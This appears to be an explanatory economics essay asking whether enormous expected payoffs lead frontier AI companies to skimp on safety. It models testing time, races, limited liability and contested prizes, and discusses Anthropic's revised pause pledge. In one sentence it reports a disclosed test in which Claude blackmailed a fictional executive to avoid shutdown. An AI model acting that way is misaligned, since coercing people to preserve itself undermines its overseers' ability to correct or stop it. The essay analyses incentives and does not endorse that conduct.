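# Do Enormous Expected Payoffs from Transformative AI Predict Corner-Cutting on Safety?

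## What does the claim say, and what would count as cutting corners?

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A handful of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, are trying to build it. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The companies' founders, staff and investors expect to make a great deal of money if they succeed. Critics, including some former employees, infer from this that the companies will take less care over safety than they should. Economists have long studied similar arguments about incentives in patent races, executive pay, failing banks and product safety.

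Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put its market value at about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and nearer $1 trillion by the end of the month. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sketched a future in which AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build on them take in about $3 trillion a year and are worth about $30 trillion. Writing about politics and the fate of even simple regulation, he also said that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to restrain it at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) drew a more direct link from the essay, that so much money will tempt the leaders of AI companies to play down risks and hide warning signs.

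### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that belief in vast returns from AI systematically weakens safety practice. In other words, the effect appears in company after company, whoever runs them, and a larger expected return would weaken practice further. The weak form is that belief in vast returns weakens safety practice under certain conditions, such as when rivals are close behind, when managers gain more from a win than they lose from a failure, or when the harm would fall on somebody else.

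Critics do not always make clear which of the two claims they hold. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) come close to the strong one in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that no bespoke structure of corporate governance would be enough to change this. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, charges every frontier company with underinvesting in safety, but attributes this to competition and what a company loses by falling behind. The charge would not apply to a company without rivals, so this is the weak claim plus a belief that its condition currently holds everywhere.

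Many people still inside the companies seem to share that belief. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described each company as under intense competitive pressure.

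In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) cites shareholders, profit and the AI race as constraints on chief executives. He also admits to years of motivated reasoning about the dangers of his own research, driven by love of the work. People can talk themselves out of worrying even without the prospect of an enormous payoff, so it is harder to attribute carelessness to the payoff when there is one.

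In reply to its critics, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has sought "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. If customers will pay for safety, a bigger market is a reason to take more care, not less. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then working at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that care is often profitable, because customers pay less for products they can see are dangerous, courts award damages, and regulators impose penalties. They noted that drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet have not obviously competed by cutting safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay for a larger part of the harm they do. This argument rests on an analogy rather than a measurement, but it counts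 against the strong claim. It is also consistent with the weak claim, because Askell and colleagues doubted that the same pressures are as strong in AI, where buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is.

A defender of the weak claim can always rescue it by adding another condition after the fact, so it is worth testing only if the conditions are specified in advance.

### Four features of a payoff

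Part of the confusion comes from the word "payoff", which can mean the prize for winning or the expected payoff, the sum of the possible gains and losses, each weighted by its probability. A company with a 10 percent chance of gaining $1 trillion and a 90 percent chance of losing $50 billion has an expected payoff of $55 billion. The prize is about eighteen times that, and a large prize can even come with a negative expected payoff. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental tasks). Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them, a danger that someone looking only at expected payoffs would miss. Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push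 AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The size of the prize is also different from the shape of the payoff. A convex payoff gains more from a good outcome than it loses from an equally bad one. The standard example is a stock option. An option to buy a share at $100 gains $50 if the price goes from $100 to $150, and loses nothing if the price drops to $50. Now let a manager bet the company on a coin toss between those two prices. A shareholder breaks even on average, while the option holder gains $25 on average, so the option holder has a reason to like the toss. Giving the shareholder a thousand times as many shares changes nothing about this, since a thousand times zero is still zero. (A cautious shareholder would like the toss less as the stakes grew.)

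A company's owners may not bear all the losses it causes. Limited liability is the legal rule that owners can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, its owners lose $10 billion and other people bear the remaining $90 billion. Askell and colleagues noted that an AI company may give the worst cases too little weight if its ability to pay caps what a catastrophe would cost it. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. A company that saves $1 million by skipping a test, and so adds a 1 percent chance of $500 million in harm to bystanders, imposes an expected cost of $5 million on them. Askell and colleagues used the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A buyer who knows about bad brakes can ask for a lower price, but a pedestrian can't. Limited liability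 and externalities overlap, but even a firm rich enough to pay every claim can create an externality if nobody can bring a claim.

The last feature is competition for the prize. A contest is a competition in which arriving earlier raises a competitor's chance of taking the prize from rivals. In an illustrative model by the economist Li Gan, a company one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are tied. The prize is the same size in both cases, so the higher chance of winning is the reward for speed.

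Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these features in a model of three companies. Each company bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which is the externality, and each can win the commercial prize by arriving early, which is the contest. With both forces present, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure Gan took from a published scenario and did not estimate. Removing only the contest lowers it to 12 percent, removing only the externality lowers it to 33 percent, and a common rule that removes both lowers it to 6 percent. The two separate reductions add up to far more than the joint one because each force makes the other worse, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the danger is due to competition. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would put half of their computing power into research,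 so the results partly reflect that choice.

In Gan's equations, multiplying every sum of money by ten changes no company's behavior, because the prize and the value a catastrophe would destroy both grow tenfold. Companies respond instead to how much of the total depends on beating the others. Other models may well give different answers, but an enormous prize is not by itself an argument for the strong claim.

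Outside a model the features tend to arrive together. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied competition among scientists to publish first, and their starting point is that the most promising projects attract the most entrants. A big prize brings its own crowd. Anyone who finds hasty work on big prizes then has to ask whether the prize or the crowd was responsible. Different bodies of evidence help with different parts of the problem:

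| Feature | What to ask | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | How much is there to win? | Models of a developer with no rivals; research projects whose promise scientists can score in advance; studies of how stakes affect people's judgment of danger |
| Shape of the payoff | Does a win add more than an equally bad outcome takes away? | Executives' stock options; firms just short of a profit target |
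| Competition for the prize | Does speed take the prize from someone else? | Models of races; scientists competing to publish first |
| Who bears the losses | How much of the harm comes back to the decision-maker? | Firms close to failure; product and worker safety; liability law |

The AI companies' own record bears on all four rows at once, which makes it the most relevant evidence and also the hardest to interpret.

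### Signs of corner-cutting

A decision-maker cuts corners when it takes less care than it would if it bore all the harm, or less than it has promised. An economist would want the first standard, but nobody can observe how much care a company would have taken if it bore all the harm. The second standard is narrower and much easier to check.

For a list of what care involves, Askell and colleagues are a reasonable start. They describe responsible development as testing for safety and security during development, studying a system's likely social effects before release, delaying release until the developer has established that the system is safe enough, and being willing to abandon a project that fails a high bar. Corner-cutting should show up as a retreat from these things, and an outsider with some access could look for:

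- Shorter testing. Testers get less time than they had for the last comparable model, or the company releases the model before they finish.
- Fewer safety staff, or less computing power for safety research. Shares tell more than totals, because a company that triples in size can hire safety researchers and still thin them out.
- Loosened thresholds. A threshold here is a test result or level of risk at which the company has undertaken to stop, or to add safeguards.
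- Withheld reports. Hilton and colleagues complained that companies hold a great deal of private information about the limits of their systems and safeguards, have only weak duties to share it, and bind staff with broad confidentiality agreements.
- Overruled objections. Managers release a system against the advice of the people they employ to judge its safety, and leave no written reason.

No single sign shows whether a company is cutting corners. Testing can get shorter because the testers have better tools, and safety staff are sometimes wrong. A bigger safety budget doesn't prove that a company is being careful, either. When Gan raises the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent at every company in the model, the companies also race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 percent to about 54 percent. A count of withheld reports also misses the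 unflattering results that companies disclose. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that Claude had blackmailed a fictional executive in a test to avoid being shut down, which Axios mentions as the sort of thing a company might prefer to hide.

All this is different from openly deciding to accept a risk, where the company states the risk, the evidence and its reasons before it acts, and then keeps to the rules it has announced. Moving fast can be such a decision. Even in Gan's model, which emphasizes the dangers of speed, delay is not always safer. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra months, slowing down would only lengthen the time people are exposed to dangerous systems. Amodei defends continued development by arguing that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies, and he wants to use their lead to build more carefully. Bengio rejects that kind of argument outright, but each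 side can read the other's reasons.

A company that is open about its risks may still be cutting corners. It could announce a 5 percent chance of disaster, keep every promise, and still take far less care than it would if it bore all the harm. Anthropic's share prospectus, for example, included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan. Investors can read that warning and decide whether to buy, but it gives no such choice to people who would bear the risk without owning shares. So a broken promise or a hidden report is fairly direct evidence of corner-cutting, while an open decision to run a risk needs a further argument about whether the company's reasons still justify it once everyone's losses are counted.

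It is hard to judge whether Anthropic cut corners when it changed its pledge to pause. In September 2023, the company published a policy that committed it to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe, as the personal blog Tech Trenches recounts in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), whose signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It was published on November 18, just before the share listing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Anthropic still cites the policy as a guide to when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards, according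 to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026). The company certainly loosened a threshold, but it published the new text, and Amodei has argued for caution about fixed rules because lines that look important in advance often turn out to be silly. How much weight that reason deserves depends on whether the old commitment was about to become expensive to keep.

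### Prediction, causation and natural experiments

Tech Trenches compares the pledge with Anthropic's valuation, which was around $4 billion when the company promised to pause and some 250 times as much by late November 2026. Over the same years, models also became more capable and the company gained experience with its own rules. The growing payoff may have caused the policy change, or faster technical progress may have raised both the company's value and what it would lose by pausing. One company changing one policy is not enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

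Large expected payoffs predict corner-cutting if the two tend to occur together. A regulator can use that pattern to decide whom to inspect first, whatever the reason for it. The claim that large expected payoffs cause corner-cutting is stronger, because it implies that changing the payoff would change the behavior. A board that wants to make its managers more careful by altering their pay needs this causal claim. Suppose that bold managers seek out firms that pay in stock options. Options will then predict risk-taking, but a board that abolishes them will still have the same bold managers.

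A natural experiment helps with this problem. It is a change in incentives that reaches some firms but not other, similar ones, for reasons unrelated to the behavior under study. The firms it missed show roughly what would have happened without the change. Chicago Booth Review (2014) describes a good example by the economists Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend. Earlier studies had found links between options and risk-taking that ranged from large to almost nothing, and had not ruled out other causes, such as changes in the business environment. Shue and Townsend used the fact that many companies fix option grants for two or three years at a time. Some fix the number of options, while others fix their value. A rising market therefore increases the value of new grants at the first kind of company but not at the second, even if no one intended to encourage the chief executive to take more risks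 that year. The companies also started their cycles in different years, which gave a second comparison. Shue and Townsend found that larger grants raised risk-taking moderately.

Even a clean result of this kind covers only what the researchers measured, which was share price volatility. It doesn't show whether a company tests its products properly.

Other comparisons are stronger evidence than a bare correlation but weaker than a natural experiment. Hill and Stein found that scientists finished more promising projects faster but did them less well, and that this pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first. If the only cause were that promising projects are harder, the pattern should have been about equally strong in both groups. Some doubt remains because scientists choose their jobs, but much less than the raw correlation would leave.

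Natural experiments are hard to find in frontier AI because there are few companies, and they choose their own investors, pay and release dates. The expected payoff, the rivalry and the possible harm have also all grown at the same time. The better causal evidence comes from other industries, and using it requires judging how closely an AI company resembles the firms studied.

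## Does a bigger prize by itself make a lone developer less careful?

A developer with no rivals can't lose the prize to someone else while it tests, so any effect of the prize has to come from its size. Suppose such a developer has built a powerful AI system and must choose how many months to test it before launch. Each month of testing makes disaster less likely by finding faults, but it also delays the payoff.

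### A model of testing time

After t months of testing, a launch ends in disaster with probability

```
p(t) = p0 · e^(−at)
```

Here p0 is the probability without any testing, and a is the monthly rate at which testing removes the danger. A successful launch earns the prize V. A disaster costs the developer the prize and a further loss L of its own, such as damages it must pay. The developer discounts future money at a rate of r a month, so a launch after t months has a present value of

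```
e^(−rt) · [V − p(t)·(V + L)]
```

Now consider one more month of testing. The delay costs the developer r times what it expects to gain, or r·[V − p(V + L)]. The testing lowers the probability of disaster by about a·p, which is worth a·p·(V + L). The developer keeps testing while the benefit exceeds the cost and launches when the two are equal. Solving for p gives the risk at which it launches:

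```
p* = [r/(a + r)] · [V/(V + L)]
```

If L is zero, the prize cancels out of the formula. With a discount rate of 2 percent a month, testing that removes danger at 18 percent a month, and a starting risk of 40 percent, the developer launches after 7.7 months, at a risk of 10 percent, whether the prize is $1 million or $1 trillion. The prize cancels because making it a thousand times larger multiplies both the cost of each month of delay and the value of avoiding a disaster by a thousand. It cancels for the same reason in Gan's model of three companies.

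The 10 percent depends heavily on the chosen rates, and nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the danger from advanced AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) fitted a scenario in which ordinary safety work removes about 8.6 percent of the danger a month, or about 23.6 percent if a company puts all its computing power into safety. In the testing model, those rates give launch risks of about 19 and 8 percent.

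The discount rate matters even more. A developer with a rate of 2 percent a month is very impatient, valuing a prize a year away at about a fifth less than the same prize today. At the 0.25 percent a month that Gan uses for AI companies, it would test for almost 19 months and launch at a risk of 1.4 percent. Anything that makes the prize worth less over time, including a rival who might get there first, works like a higher discount rate. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) discounts for the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause while it waits. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year and the danger from AI falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI is about 1 percent. Binder added that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept a larger risk from AI, because they face more danger from other causes than humanity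 as a whole does.

### When the size of the prize does matter

The prize no longer cancels out if the developer has something else to lose. Suppose this other loss, L, is $10 billion. The developer then launches at a risk of 5 percent if the prize is $10 billion, and at 9 percent if it is $90 billion. The cost of delay grows in proportion to the prize, but the cost of a disaster grows more slowly because part of it is fixed. A bigger prize therefore makes this developer less careful, but no prize can push the launch risk above r/(a + r), which is 10 percent here.

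In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a similar ceiling for a different kind of prize. He asked when people alive today should want superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, if success would give them much longer lives. People die while they wait, but a failed launch would take away the years they already have left, a loss that works like a fixed L. If the danger falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a launch risk of 6.4 percent when success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. The launch risk rises to 18.6 percent for 1,400 years, but even an endless life would raise it only to 19.2 percent.

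The effect can also run the other way. Suppose testing costs a fixed amount k each month, delay costs nothing else, and L is zero. The developer then launches at

```
p* = k/(aV)
```

If testing costs $100 million a month, a developer seeking a $10 billion prize launches after 11 months, at a 5.6 percent risk. With a $100 billion prize, it launches after almost 24 months, at a 0.56 percent risk. The bigger prize makes the developer more careful because it has more to lose and testing costs the same as before. Few AI companies are in quite this position, since launching late usually delays revenue too.

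A developer that faces both costs of delay launches at

```
p* = (rV + k) / [(a + r)·(V + L)]
```

A bigger prize raises this risk if r·L is greater than k, and lowers it if r·L is smaller. With $10 billion of its own to lose and a discount rate of 2 percent, the developer gets less careful as the prize grows if testing costs under $200 million a month, and more careful if it costs more. Either way, the launch risk gets close to 10 percent when the prize is very large, and increasing the prize further changes the risk very little. The model's result therefore counts against the strong claim, at least for a developer on its own.

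### Harm to other people

A launch risk that suits the developer can still be far too high for everyone else. Suppose a disaster would also do 9V of harm to people outside the company. A developer that ignores this harm still launches after 7.7 months, when the risk is 10 percent, while one that counts it in full waits about 20.5 months, until the risk is 1 percent. At the earlier date, the developer's expected gain of 0.9V equals other people's expected loss, so the launch has no net expected benefit.

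Whether a larger prize changes this gap depends on whether the harm grows with it. If the harm is always nine times the prize, the developer accepts ten times the right level of risk at every size of prize. If the harm stays at $90 billion, the gap shrinks as the prize grows. The developer launches at 10 percent risk each time, while the right launch risk rises from 1 percent for a $10 billion prize to 5 percent for $90 billion and 9 percent for $810 billion.

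AI is probably closer to the case in which harm grows with the prize, because the abilities that make a system valuable also let it do more damage. The harm has a limit, since a disaster can kill at most everyone alive, but the prize would have to be very large before that limit made much difference. Even at $1 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion, more than 250 times the $30 trillion of company value in Amodei's sketch.

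The calculation leaves out what other people would gain from a successful launch. If they stood to gain 9V from one and lose 9V in a disaster, the right launch risk would be 5.3 percent instead of 1 percent, which is still about half the risk the developer would accept.

The developer in the model also cares only about money. Askell and colleagues thought AI companies' other motives, such as wanting to help people, would rarely conflict with being careful. In the model, such motives raise L. A developer that counted a tenth of the harm to others as its own loss would launch at 5.3 percent, after a little over 11 months.

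### Firms that cannot pay

Courts could make the developer bear the cost of the harm it causes by ordering it to compensate the victims, but no developer can pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzed firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and then spend too little on safety because it could lose at most $100 million.

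In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. If the firm is liable for every accident it causes, it takes no care when it has very few assets, and above some level of assets, its care rises with its wealth. This is almost the opposite of the worry that an enormous prize makes a developer less careful. But Shavell's firm already has its money and can use it to compensate victims, whereas a developer can't compensate anyone with a prize that the disaster has destroyed.

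The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took too little care. A firm that takes proper care then owes nothing, so even some firms that could not pay full damages will take proper care. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that how the two rules compare depends on whether care takes only effort, as Shavell assumed, or costs money, and care costs an AI company a lot of money.

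The size of the prize can matter again when the developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose that harm to others is always nine times the prize, that courts make the developer pay whatever it can, and that it has $10 billion apart from the prize. Someone who counted all the harm would launch at 1 percent in every row below.

| Prize | Harm to others | What the developer would pay | Risk at which it launches | Months of testing |
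|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion | 1% | 20.5 |
| $10 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion | 5% | 11.6 |
| $100 billion | $900 billion | $10 billion | 9.1% | 8.2 |
| $1 trillion | $9 trillion | $10 billion | 9.9% | 7.8 |

Most of the drop in care happens as the harm grows beyond what the developer can pay. After that, another tenfold rise in the prize shortens testing by only a couple of weeks.

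There is good evidence that firms respond to this kind of protection. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up after insolvent subsidiaries. Courts in some regions had already applied a narrow rule on parent liability, so plants there served as a comparison. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose by about 5 to 9 percent at the plants whose parents had gained protection. Those plants also cut pollution-reducing changes to production by 15 to 17 percent, while their output did not measurably change. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay. The decision mainly changed who would pay for the damage and had little effect on how much the plants could earn, so it is a fairly clean test of L.

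Forcing firms to cover the harm they cause seems to make them more careful. Shavell noted that judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance, because much of the premium would cover harm they would never have paid for. Shavell (2005) later examined compulsory insurance as one remedy in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas firms to insure against damage beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially after the law. These firms also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

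Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether frontier AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion, an amount that insurers could feasibly cover, or were judgment-proof. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but many of the start-ups plausibly could not. Trout's company valuations are now out of date. Anthropic's was about $60 billion and has since passed $1 trillion. But a high market value mostly reflects expected future profit, and a disaster could wipe out much of it just as victims filed claims. The catastrophes that critics fear would also cost far more than $20 billion.

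Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, concluded that firms' inability to pay for accidents was probably not the industry's main problem. The basic theory counts only the money a firm has now, not its future profits or anything else its leaders care about. Trout doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is a guess, but it seems reasonable.

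### Would an accident destroy the prize?

Companies often have a simpler reason to be careful, since a serious accident would ruin their business. Customers would leave, regulators would step in, and the company would lose its future profits. Banking economists study the same restraint under the name "charter value". Askell and colleagues expected this restraint to work best for companies that plan to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time.

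The testing model already includes this restraint. A developer with L = 0 tests for 7.7 months only because it would lose the prize in a disaster. Fear of losing the prize lowers the risk from 40 percent to 10 percent, but isn't enough to reach the 1 percent that would be right if others stood to lose 9V.

The restraint is weaker still if the developer might cause a disaster and keep the prize anyway. Let q be the chance that a disaster costs it the prize, and keep L at zero. The launch risk becomes

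```
p* = r / [(a + r)·q]
```

If q is one half, the developer launches at 20 percent, after less than four months. If q is one quarter or less, it launches at once, without testing. The size of the prize cancels out of this calculation too.

DuPont faced a choice of this kind. For six decades it emitted PFOA (C8), a toxic chemical. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, use the case to show how lawsuits, regulation and reputation can all fail at once. An earlier account of the research, *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (2017), used internal company documents to calculate when polluting would have been profitable. Even if DuPont's managers had foreseen every later legal cost, polluting would have been the profitable choice as long as they put the chance of getting caught below 19 percent. Other users of the chemical, such as 3M, had escaped such heavy liability,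 so polluting was a reasonable bet for shareholders, even though it was terrible for everyone else.

In the abstract of another version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales identified the long delay between emitting the chemical and paying for it as the key reason lawsuits failed to deter DuPont. At the testing model's discount rate of 2 percent a month, a loss ten years away counts for only 9 percent of the same loss today. In that model, the developer would have no reason to test if a disaster cost it the full value of the prize, but only after six years.

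When an AI failure would be sudden and easy to trace to one company, the threat to the prize should encourage care. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. For example, when people use an AI system to make intimate images of someone without consent, the victim suffers harm that may never affect the developer. A company could therefore test thoroughly for failures that would make headlines and neglect slower ones that do more damage in total.

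## What does a race with rivals add?

The developer in the testing model could take as long as it liked without losing the prize to anyone. Now suppose that a rival is building a similar system and has a constant chance, q, of launching first in any month and taking the whole prize. The developer adds q to its discount rate, so if it has nothing else to lose, it launches at a risk of

```
p* = (r + q) / (a + r + q)
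```

With the same rates as before, a q of 4 percent cuts testing from 7.7 months to 2.6 and raises the launch risk from 10 percent to 25 percent. If q is 10 percent, the developer doesn't test at all.

The value of the prize cancels here too, but a bigger prize can still raise the launch risk by attracting more rivals. If each rival adds 2 percent a month to q, the launch risk is 18 percent with one rival, 25 percent with two and 40 percent with five.

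A bigger prize can also widen the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the developer still earns W after a rival launches safely. The launch risk becomes

```
p* = [r + q·(1 − W/V)] / (a + r + q)
```

If q is 4 percent and W is $50 billion, the developer launches at a risk of about 17 percent for a $100 billion prize and about 24 percent for a $1 trillion prize. If W grew in proportion to the prize, the risk would stay at 17 percent. If coming second were as good as winning, the developer would launch at 8 percent, a lower risk than it would accept with no rival, because it could let the rival take the risk instead.

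These formulas take q as given. In a real race, the rival also chooses how long to test, and it watches the developer while deciding.

### Teams that choose once

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modeled both sides of this choice. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

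A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the others. Enmity measures how much less a team values another team's success than its own, so a company that would earn nothing as runner-up has an enmity of 1 even if it has no hostility toward its rivals.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability counts. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, where e measures how bad losing is, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. With n teams, the cut also reduces its expected payoff by ε/n, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(e·n), so teams take less care when there are more of them, when losing is worse, and when capability counts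 for less.

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones. When they also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and it has to cut precautions if that lead is small. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case where μ is 2, which means capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

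| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If capability and enmity both matter little, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks on safety. When μ is 4 and enmity is one half, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

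The size of the prize doesn't appear in this model because Armstrong and colleagues measure everything on a scale from disaster to victory. It does appear if the scale is in dollars. Suppose a disaster costs a company L on top of the prize V, and a loser earns nothing. The company's enmity is then V/(V + L). If L is $10 billion, raising the prize from $10 billion to $90 billion raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.9. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 23 to 38 percent. It can't exceed 42 percent however large the prize, so there is a ceiling here, as there was for the lone developer.

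### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on the strong assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped this assumption in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In their model of two states, luck also affects who wins, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. Less decisive races are usually safer because cutting corners improves that chance less.

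When states learn each other's strength, they cut corners if they are close and take more care if they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this open information is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own strength when the race is very decisive, and safer otherwise. In their main illustration, open information becomes more dangerous once decisiveness passes 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead a tenth as large as the one a state could gain by dropping all precautions gives it about a 65 percent chance of winning.

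They offer Cold War examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own, but by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had four. Better information would have calmed that race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 instead intensified competition, since President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program a low priority until then. These are interpretations of history chosen to fit the model, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't test it.

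In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's work also contributes to the danger. The larger the loser's share of the danger, the less care both sides take, because each gets less protection from its own precautions. This matters for AI because a company in second place may still be training dangerous systems.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two states over time. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level with its rival has less need to gamble on safety. The dangerous case is a capable laggard that badly wants to win, because it can win only by cutting corners. If there is less enmity or the laggard is weaker, the race is more dangerous when the two states are level. Greater enmity never made the race safer in the model.

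They also found that making a risky technology somewhat safer can increase the total danger by leading states to deploy versions they otherwise wouldn't. Gan found a milder effect in a model where more productive safety research makes companies race faster, which offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

### The price of one more month

Gan derives a formula for how much an extra month must improve safety before a racing company will accept the delay. In the model, three companies pass through a period that begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5 percent.

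Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe, so a total of 0.01 means roughly a 1 percent chance. (Large totals convert less simply, and 1.39 means 75 percent.) A "hurdle" of 5 percent a month means that a company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers this total by at least 0.05. For a racing company the hurdle is

```
N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π
```

- N is the number of companies.
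- r is the monthly discount rate.
- κ is the strength of the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- π is the contested share, meaning the part of the industry's total value that goes only to the winner.

If the whole industry arrived a month earlier, it would add D to the danger. One company that speeds up alone adds only D/N, and it gains r from being paid sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning. It keeps speeding up as long as D/N is smaller than the sum of these gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula for the hurdle.

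Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 7.5 percent and a contested share of one half, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3 percent a month. If arriving first won nothing, the hurdle would be N·r, or 0.75 percent. It would be 0.25 percent under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone to maximize the companies' joint value. This is lower because the rule counts all the danger, and because no company takes the prize from another when all of them arrive a month earlier. A racing company would therefore refuse some month-long delays that are more than 30 times as valuable as the minimum the common rule would accept.

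The contested share is

```
π = Π / (Π + N·B)
```

where Π is the winner's prize and B is what each company keeps even if it loses. If B is $100 billion and the prize is $300 billion, π is one half. Multiply both by ten and π is still one half, so the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. If the prize alone grows to $3 trillion, π rises to 0.91 and the hurdle to about 14 percent.

The results depend heavily on the contested share. Lowering it to one quarter, with κ unchanged, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Raising it to three quarters leads the companies to choose the largest research share the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

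The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent by lengthening the period from 18 months to 69. If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the chance is still 47 percent. Even without that limit, the rule serves only the companies, since it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

If only one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. The company that slowed down would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise would be hard to keep. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves each company free to set its own speed.

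### How much of this did Gan assume?

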